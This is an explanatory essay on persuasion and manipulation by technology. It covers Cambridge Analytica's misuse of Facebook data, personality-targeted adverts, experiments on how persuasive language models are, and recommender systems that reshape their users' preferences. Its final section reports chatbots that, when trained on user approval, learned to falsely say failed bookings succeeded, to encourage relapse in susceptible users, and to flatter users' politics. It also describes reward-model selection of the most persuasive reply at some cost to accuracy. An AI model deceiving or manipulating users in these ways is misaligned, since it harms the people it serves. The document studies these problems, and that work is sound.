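The researchers could study the targeting only because Meta decided to open its data. Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital rights organisation, wants Meta to be required to publish every category that each advertiser uses for each advert. A journalist could then check the profile a council had pieced together from these categories without needing special access. Publication would reveal less about adverts for which the platform chose the audience, because the advertiser's categories would only partly explain who saw them.

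In 2011 a House of Lords committee that examined behaviour change policy said a government can be open about an intervention either by telling people directly or by making sure that a perceptive person could notice it. Anyone could see that the Covid posters were meant to be alarming. A teenager who searches for a booter and gets a warning from the NCA can probably work out why. But a woman who hears a fire-safety advert on her kitchen speaker cannot tell that she is hearing it because she bought a candle, unless the advert says so.

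## Cambridge Analytica, personality targeting and persuasion by AI

SCL Group, the British company best known for targeting voters by personality, began by selling behavioural research to governments. Originally called Strategic Communication Laboratories, it grew out of a research institute that Nigel Oakes had set up around 1990. Its main product for governments and armed forces was "target audience analysis", which involved interviewing people in a population to find out which groups a client could influence and what might change their behaviour. Britain's Ministry of Defence paid for this kind of analysis, and Canada paid SCL to teach it at a NATO centre in Latvia in 2015. The US State Department later gave SCL a contract worth about $500,000 for research to help counter Islamic State propaganda.

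SCL sold similar services to political parties and claimed to have worked on more than 100 election campaigns across five continents. In one brochure it took credit for "anti-election rallies" that discouraged opposition supporters from voting in Nigeria in 2007. These claims come from the company's marketing, so they are better evidence of what it offered than of what it achieved. From about 2014, SCL operated mostly under the name Cambridge Analytica.

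### How Cambridge Analytica got the Facebook data

In October 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sent Parliament its final findings on the company. The ICO had examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents.

The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University whose Facebook personality quiz app was used by about 300,000 people. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings. Facebook estimates that Kogan's app collected data about up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz answers to work out how the pages people "liked" were related to their personalities, then predicted the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.

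Facebook restricted apps' access to friends' data in April 2014, with a grace period for existing apps. In May Kogan asked Facebook to extend his access for research, and Facebook refused. His app continued to collect data during the grace period, and in June his company signed a contract to sell the data, or predictions based on it, to SCL. SCL eventually received data covering about 30 million registered US voters.

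Nobody seriously disputes that this was an abuse of personal data. Most of the people affected had never used the app, and Kogan sold data he had told Facebook was for research. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook over this and other privacy failures. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, accepted a seven-year ban from acting as a company director.

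### What the company did with it

SCL matched the Facebook data to its existing records by name, date of birth and location. It then used machine learning to score each voter on traits such as party loyalty and personality, and grouped similar voters so that campaigns could advertise to them.

The ICO found little unusual in these methods. SCL mostly used free, widely available software and tried different standard models to see which predicted best. The models had some success with the people whose data SCL used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. The largest consumer database it listed had about 3,000 data points on 100 million people, and the personality data had ten data points on 30 million. Some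 SCL staff doubted what their managers were telling the public.

The ICO could not establish whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data, but it suspected that the data had played some part in advertising for the 2016 US presidential election. It concluded that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data Kogan gave SCL covered American voters. The company's only work for the Leave.EU campaign was a limited analysis of UK Independence Party membership records.

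The ICO was investigating the use of personal data, so its findings don't cover everything the company may have done. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary committee that had questioned the ICO called the ICO's letter narrow. He pointed out that it didn't address a recent Channel 4 News report that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had tried to deter Black Americans from voting. The campaign denied this.

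### The claim that it swung elections

Stahl (2023) argues in *Manipulation*, a chapter of an AI ethics textbook, that targeting by AI helped cause both Trump's victory and the vote for Brexit. He reasons that both results were close, so changing the minds of a few per cent of voters would have been enough.

Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so even a small effect on voters in those states could have decided the election. But the narrow margin does not show that Cambridge Analytica's advertisements had any effect. Testing this would have required withholding the advertisements from randomly chosen voters and comparing how the two groups voted, which nobody did.

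Experiments with other campaigns suggest that political advertising usually has a small effect. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential race, in 59 randomised experiments. On average, the advertisements changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the advertisement or the audience. In 2020 Minali Aggarwal and colleagues randomised a real $8.9 million online campaign against Trump that targeted two million voters in five closely fought states. It had no detectable effect on overall turnout, but it seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points among likely Joe Biden supporters and lower it by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters.

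Effects of that size could decide an extremely close election, so these experiments do not rule out some influence by Cambridge Analytica, but they make it unlikely that the company had the power its salesmen claimed.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The company's central idea, that people respond better to messages that suit their personality, can be tested separately. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) describes three advertising campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran on Facebook, which reached about 3.7 million people.

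Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used "likes". In their database of people who had taken a 100-question personality test and shared their Facebook likes, fans of the science fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, while people who liked the page "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers advertised to people with likes of each kind.

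The first campaign, for a beauty retailer, showed advertisements designed for introverts and for extraverts to both groups. The second, for a crossword app, did the same with openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty. The third advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience and compared the company's usual energetic message with a quieter one: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

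The table combines the researchers' figures for each campaign. The first two campaigns used the mismatched advertisement as the comparison, and the third used the usual one.

| Product | People reached | Clicked: matched / comparison | Bought or installed: matched / comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 0.33% / 0.33% | 0.015% / 0.010% |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 1.52% / 1.11% | 0.66% / 0.51% |
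| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 0.73% / 0.56% | 0.37% / 0.32% |

The widely quoted claim that matching raises purchases by 50% comes from the beauty result, which was 238 purchases against 152 in a campaign that reached more than three million people. Matching therefore led to about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people who saw a matched advertisement. That is useful to a retailer if the advertisements are cheap, but it is far from controlling what people do. The crossword result came entirely from people low in openness. Among people high in openness, slightly more installed the app after seeing the mismatched advertisement than the matched one.

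### Whether Facebook's delivery system explains the result

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that these campaigns were not randomised experiments. The researchers chose the audiences, but within each audience Facebook decided who saw which advertisement, using the auction described earlier and its own predictions of who would respond. Some people may also have seen more than one version.

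This could make matching look effective even if it made no difference to anyone. If the extravert advertisement happened to get a few early sales among extraverts, Facebook would show it to more extraverts like those buyers. The introvert advertisement, without those early sales, would reach people in the same audience who were less likely to buy. The extravert advertisement would then sell more to extraverts.

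In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that delivery systems can distort field studies, but think it very unlikely that this explains their results. In the first two campaigns both audiences saw both kinds of advertisement, so the results can't simply be due to one advertisement being better or one audience buying more. To produce these results, Facebook's system would have had to favour the *matched* advertisements across campaigns with different products and designs.

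The reply makes the objection less likely to account for the whole measured effect. Part of that effect could still come from Facebook's choice of people, because a system that looks for likely buyers might well find them more easily when an advertisement suits its audience. The advertisements also did not get equal exposure. In the crossword campaign's low-openness audience, 18,210 people saw the matched advertisement and 8,926 saw the mismatched one.

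Burtch and colleagues showed that Facebook's newer A/B tests have the same problem, so those tests would not settle the matter, although Matz and colleagues suggested that they could. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) also warns advertisers about this problem. A better test would include, for each combination of message and audience, a randomly chosen group that saw no advertisement.

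Other critics pointed out that a mismatched advertisement is a weak comparison. A company deciding whether to pay for personality targeting needs to know whether it works better than an ordinary advertisement, and only the puzzle game campaign tested that. But that campaign had no extraverted audience, so its quieter message may just have been better written, though the researchers argue that this cannot explain the whole difference.

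Some evidence suggests that personality matching also works in politics. Stahl hopes that people who understand how others are trying to influence them will be able to accept or reject the influence. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested this hope with real political advertisements from Facebook. The researchers used a language model to predict which advertisements would appeal to people high or low in openness. Pop-up warnings did not remove the persuasive advantage of the targeted advertisements.

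### What makes a language model persuasive

Cambridge Analytica's approach required people to write each advertisement in advance and use profiles to choose who should see it. A language model can instead write a new argument for each person and answer that person's objections as they come up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used three experiments with 76,977 British adults to study what makes such models persuasive.

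Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models, then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. The experiments covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effects below are the difference in average agreement between the two groups. An effect of ten points means that people moved an average of ten points along the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

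GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than when participants read a 200-word argument it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Personal tailoring added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one. The researchers gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, and for some models also details such as age, gender and party. The wording of the model's instructions mattered more. Telling it to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from persuasion research, appealing to the listener's own moral values and a method called deep canvassing, did worse than the simple instruction.

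So the personal targeting that Cambridge Analytica advertised made little difference here. This does not settle what personal data can do, because these models had a few facts about a stranger, while a company's assistant may have years of a user's conversations. A smaller experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, with 900 participants, was more worrying. In short debates, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal details, but not when it lacked them. For short political chats, the estimate of 0.43 points is more reliable because it comes from a much larger sample.

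### Learning from the conversations that worked

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn the industry's techniques from records of what had worked, and they tried two methods.

They first trained openly available models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that some of these conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. A model that copied them would learn many things that had nothing to do with their success, much as a shop can credit its advertising for purchases that regular customers would have made anyway.

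The method that worked used a reward model, which is a model trained to score another model's output. They trained it on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how participants' opinions had changed. It learned to take a conversation so far, together with a possible next reply, and predict how persuaded the person would be. Each time a participant wrote something, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score:

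chosen reply = the r with the highest R(conversation so far, r)

All the drafts answer the same person at the same moment, so how easily that person changes their mind has less influence on which draft is chosen. The method raised the persuasive effect of the openly available models by 2.3 points. The smallest, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 and became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.

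Meta's AdLlama, described earlier, learned in a similar way, but from predicted clicks. The score here is a predicted change of opinion, which is closer to what a campaigner wants. Anyone with enough recorded conversations and a measure of their outcome could do the same. Developers of ordinary chatbots also train them with reward models, but these usually predict users' or raters' approval.

### What happened to accuracy

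The reward model scored replies only by how persuasive they were likely to be, so nothing in the score discouraged false claims. Using it lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the openly available models. Training by imitation had raised that share by 4.9 points, so learning from past conversations does not always make a model less truthful.

Other changes that made models more persuasive reduced their accuracy more. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The March 2025 version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower.

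The researchers had a language model check 466,769 claims against web searches, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The researchers also estimated that combining all the most persuasive methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. The model would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or between six and seven, would be false or misleading. The average model in the experiments made fewer than six checkable claims per conversation, about one of which was inaccurate.

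The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason they persuade. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the earlier formula, a stream of claims changes P(s), a person's beliefs, and can do so just as effectively when many of them are wrong.

### Against debate champions and canvassers

Those experiments could not show whether models are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a model.

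The human persuaders included 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another 56 were competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues for everyone and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Another 19 were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. The best persuaders in these three groups could win up to £1,000.

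| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | How far AI was ahead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

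Most of the debaters returned for a second round with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 with coaching when the researchers compared each round separately, but the debaters' improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So the AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can say in the time available, and there is little sign that it understands people better than a champion debater does.

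The format helped the AI. The researchers stopped participants from pasting text to keep out AI-written replies, which also meant the humans could not use prepared answers. Canvassers also normally rely on their voice and physical presence, which they could not use in a text chat.

People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to people feeling they had learned a lot.

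In a final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than a control group, while those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21p more. This is a modest test, because the sums were small and people had only just received the money, but it shows that the AI could change what people did as well as what they said.

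### How much was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. For the political conversations, the median gap was ten months, and 2,782 people answered.

| Persuader | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

Allowing for the margin of error, the AI's remaining effect is between 0.4 and 3.3 points, while the humans' effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The follow-up was not in the study's original plan, so its results deserve a little more caution.

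The remaining 1.9 points are about 14% of the AI's original effect, whereas around 40% remained after a month in the 2025 experiments. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The lasting part may be a change in beliefs rather than tastes. For example, a person who remembers a good argument about housing policy may want the same things as before but have a different belief about how to get them.

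### Paid attention and scarce attention

The participants in all these studies were paid. In the political conversations with AI and human experts, they typically spent 14 minutes on a policy question they had not chosen, which is more time than most people give a campaign.

If a campaign offered a chatbot to a million voters, and 1% of them talked to it for long enough to be persuaded by 12.9 points, the average effect across all the voters would be about 0.13 points. An advertisement that reached half of the voters and moved them by only half a point would have an average effect of 0.25 points, almost twice as much.

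How far a chatbot can shift people's opinions also depends on the topic. In an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. People had already heard a great deal about both candidates, and familiar opinions are probably harder to change than opinions about an obscure policy.

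Hackenburg and colleagues mention another possible limit, that people may learn to dismiss arguments they know come from AI. There is little sign of this so far, since research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

Attention is easier to get for companies whose chatbots people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose assistants every week, some of them about politics, and they start these conversations themselves. A company that wanted its assistant to favour one side would not have to pay for their attention. It could also reach the same person repeatedly, which might renew an effect that would otherwise fade. No experiment has yet measured how months of such conversations affect people's opinions.

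## Recommender systems and chatbots that change the users they learn from

A company can deliberately make its chatbot favour one side of an argument, but software can also come to influence its users without anyone intending it, because influencing them raises the score it was designed to maximise. Most research on this unintended influence is theory and simulation, and the evidence from real users is newer and more mixed.

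### Russell's argument about predictable users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell considers an algorithm that chooses posts to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on a post. He argues that the algorithm can do better than learn what each user likes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, in a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his later BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*, he claimed that these algorithms are already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

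Suppose a site has two kinds of post. One reader clicks on either kind half the time, so the site gets 0.5 clicks per post from him whatever it shows. Another reader clicks on the first kind 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time. Her average interest in the two kinds is the same as his, but once the site has learned her taste, it can show her only the first kind and get 0.9 clicks per post. It would gain 0.4 clicks per post by changing his tastes to match hers.

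Predictable users benefit the site only if they also click, since a reader who reliably ignores everything is predictable too. Russell's argument requires the algorithm to choose some posts because of their effect on later clicks. A feed full of extreme posts would not show that he is right, because such posts may attract clicks as soon as they appear, and an algorithm would then show them even if they never changed anybody.

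### Preferences as part of the state

Researchers usually describe this problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the user's preferences to the things an action can change. If θ is everything that affects how she judges what she sees, including her beliefs and emotions, then

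T(θ′ | θ, a)

is the probability that action a, such as showing her a post, changes θ into θ′. A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period is trying to maximise the sum of R(θₜ, aₜ), where R is the expected number of clicks at time t from a person whose preferences at that time are θₜ. The recommender does not need to represent θ or know that it exists. It only has to learn which sequences of posts lead to more clicks.

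For example, suppose an app makes ten recommendations to a woman, each of either item A or item B. She clicks on A with probability 0.5. She clicks on B with probability 0.3 at first, but that probability rises by 0.1 each time the app shows her B, up to 0.8.

A short-sighted system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A. The same comparison comes up every time, so it expects 5.0 clicks over the ten rounds. A system that plans ahead shows B every time and expects

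0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + (5 × 0.8) = 6.5

If p is her current probability of clicking on B and n is the number of rounds left, the most clicks the app can expect is

V(n, p) = the larger of 0.5 + V(n − 1, p) and p + V(n − 1, p′)

where p′ is p + 0.1 or 0.8, whichever is smaller. The first option is to show A, which leaves her as she was. The second is to show B, which changes what every later round is worth. A short-sighted system leaves out both V terms on the right.

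| Rounds | Expected clicks from showing A | Expected clicks from showing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

The planning system gains from changing her only if it looks at least six rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences who cannot change back. If the system can earn more per round in the long run after the change than it ever could before, it will make the change, however much it loses at first, as long as it plans far enough ahead.

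By the end, the app's log shows that the woman clicks on B 80% of the time, and anyone reading it would conclude that she prefers B to an item she clicks on half the time. Unlike the pension records, which mostly reflected a default, the log may accurately reflect what she now likes. But it doesn't record that she likes B because of what the app showed her.

We also can't use the model to decide whether the influence is objectionable. B might be opera, which she has learned to enjoy, or online betting. Her tastes may have changed, or she may only have formed a habit or learned something about B. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own examples. The same mathematics can describe two stories, even though most people would welcome the influence in one and condemn it in the other.

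### Loops that need no planning

A short-sighted system can produce the same result by accident. Recommenders often show a few items at random to find out how people respond. If the app happens to show B three times, the woman's probability of clicking on it reaches 0.6. She is now more likely to click on B than on A, so a short-sighted system that keeps its estimates up to date will show her B from then on.

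Franklin and colleagues call this a "runaway feedback-loop". Ranking by popularity adds the behaviour of other users to the loop. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines experiments with simulations of ranked news. Participants preferred items near the top of the list and items that matched their politics. Participants with more extreme views were more likely to engage actively.

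Those habits are enough to push extreme items up the list. Suppose 80 moderate readers each have a 5% chance of liking a moderate article, and 20 extreme readers each have a 40% chance of liking an extreme one. The moderate article gets about four likes and the extreme one about eight. If the site ranks by likes, the extreme article goes to the top, where moderate readers are more likely to click on it. In the study, rewarding engagement made extreme content more visible, while personalisation had the strongest effect on polarisation. Both results concern clicks, so they do not show that anyone's views changed.

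The people who write posts adapt as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. It argues that many problems people blame on either the algorithm or human nature come from the two together.

Planning further ahead sometimes helps. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the site less, so a system with a longer planning horizon may learn not to show it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Shortening the horizon removes the reason to show B in the earlier example but brings back the reason to show clickbait, so no single horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

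### Whether algorithms find the incentive

An algorithm can have an incentive to change its users without acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied what determines whether it does. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by modelling its users better, by changing what they like, or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers call an incentive "hidden" if the program learns as though the incentive did not exist. Designers often unknowingly rely on such incentives staying hidden.

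They tested programs on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. The researchers set the programs to maximise only the current reward, so they should have defected. A program that cooperated was giving up reward now to get more later, much as the planning app does by showing B.

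Ordinary learning algorithms almost always defected. Many programs cooperated once the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. None of the copies planned ahead, but those that had been cooperating were getting higher rewards when they were compared, so they were more likely to be copied. One simple algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without population-based training. It usually repeated its last move, so it credited the current move with rewards that the previous move had produced.

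Population-based training had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender. Predictions improved faster, and the simulated readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had programmed the readers to become more interested in whatever appeared at the top, so the simulation is not evidence of whether real readers do. It does suggest that changing the training method without changing the goal can make a system exploit that tendency more.

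A company that tries several recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks makes a similar selection by hand. The company could choose the version that changes its users most, even though each version might be optimised only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent such effects by constantly moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that any later gain from its actions would go to another program. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

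Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define "user tampering" in a way that separates Russell's mechanism from the ordinary pursuit of clicks. A recommender exploits user tampering when, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect preferences. Under this definition, showing extreme posts that are popular straight away does not count as user tampering.

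In the paper's simulation, a recommender sends a user 30 political posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the posts to find out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly sent left-wing users right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it sent them the left-wing posts they had become keener on. It did the reverse to right-wing users, and it left centrists alone. If eight opposing posts were enough to bring the strong left user to the maximum, the recommender would lose about 8 × 0.3, or 2.4, clicks on those posts and gain about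 15 × 0.35, or 5.3, clicks on the next 15.

However, the polarising strategy earned only slightly more clicks than a simple recommender that chose sources at random for ten posts, then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy anyway. The result is also somewhat reassuring, because a company in this position could give up deliberate polarisation and lose few clicks.

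The result depends on the rule that opposing posts polarise people. This rule is based on work by Christopher Bail and colleagues, whose 2018 field experiment on Twitter found a clear effect among Republicans but not among Democrats. The paper also uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably and represents them all by the probability of a click, so a simulated user who "becomes more left-wing" has only become more likely to click on left-wing posts.

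### Penalising a recommender for changing people

One proposed solution, from *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), is to predict clicks from a model of the user's original opinions and use those predictions as the reward. In the example with A and B, each showing of B would then score 0.3, however much the woman had come to like it. Ten showings of B would score 3.0, compared with 5.0 for A, so the system would have no incentive to change her opinions.

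But people also change for their own reasons. If the woman became interested in B because a friend recommended it, the system would keep showing her A. Kasirzadeh and Evans make this objection with the example of a user who becomes interested in politics but whose feed still doesn't reflect it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to allow for preference changes that would happen without a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under an unreleased recommender. They compare this with the predicted preferences under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The new recommender's reward is the sum of three scores for the items users choose, which value those items by the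 users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, with these results:

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by original preferences | Judged by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
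| Planning, with the new reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary planning system scored best when judged by its users' final preferences and worst when judged by their initial ones. It had pushed them towards a kind of content where their choices were less random, as Russell predicted. The new reward largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper describes this as slightly lower engagement, though few companies would consider a fall of that size slight. For recommenders trained on the learned model of users instead of directly on the simulated users, the fall was about 14%.

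The learned model also overestimated the manipulative recommender's score. It estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the planning system trained on that model, while the true score was 3.36. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order.

These users followed a formula the researchers chose, in a setting built so that a planning system could gain by manipulating them. To use the method on real people, a company would have to assume how people's choices relate to their preferences, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal this. Random recommendations are also an odd model of life without a recommender, since people would then ask friends or follow writers they trust. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have on preferences.

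### Whose preferences should count

Even a designer who could observe every change in a person's preferences and predict the effect of every action would have to decide which of those preferences the system should satisfy. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. No policy is therefore best by both his current preferences and the ones he would have as a believer.

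If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him is worthwhile from the third exposure onwards. The researchers compare eight standards in all, and argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement implicitly use this one.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
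| The person at the end | Any change is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| The person at the start | People cannot change their minds, and may end up miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that |
| The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Often the system can do almost nothing |
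| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| An ideal version of the person | Somebody has to decide which version is ideal |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Often the system can do nothing at all |

Judging by the person's original preferences can require a system to change people, even though this standard sounds like the safest choice. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. If he became one, he would hate it and want to stop. A system that served his original ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there.

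The last standard in the table has the clearest appeal. It allows a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A reading tutor might pass if the child would agree that being able to read is better, whether they disliked books or loved them. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

Carroll and colleagues find a counterexample to each standard, but a better one could still exist. Their model also cannot directly express people's preferences about having their preferences changed, which Franklin and colleagues thought were the best guide to when people should mind such changes. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help friends whose tastes are changing without having a theory of how to do it, and they hope AI systems might do the same. Unlike most friends, however, the companies that run these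 systems may earn money from users' clicks.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Chatbot developers usually pay people to rate answers. Learning from users is cheaper because they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might happen if a developer trained a model on these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and mostly used the same model to simulate the users.

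In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. They disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and it learned to encourage them. A third chatbot advised people who were unsure whether to try something risky, and learned to leave out the drawbacks. A fourth learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

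Most people seeking therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse, so the researchers also ran a test in which only 2% of the therapy users were easily led. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest properly. It recognised them from details in their background descriptions, even when these did not call them gullible.

To see why such a small group can matter, suppose that 80% of ordinary users approve of a responsible answer and 20% approve of a harmful one. Among susceptible users, 30% approve of the responsible answer and 90% approve of the harmful one.

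| Chatbot's policy | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers for everyone | 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 21.4% |
| Responsible answers for everyone | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0% |
| Harmful answers for susceptible users only | 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2% |

The policy that is worst for the susceptible users gets the highest approval overall. A developer who looked only at the average would see a small improvement. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

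Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the booking chatbot then learned to talk people out of their trips, for instance by mentioning the weather at their destination, instead of lying about the ticket.

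When the researchers asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

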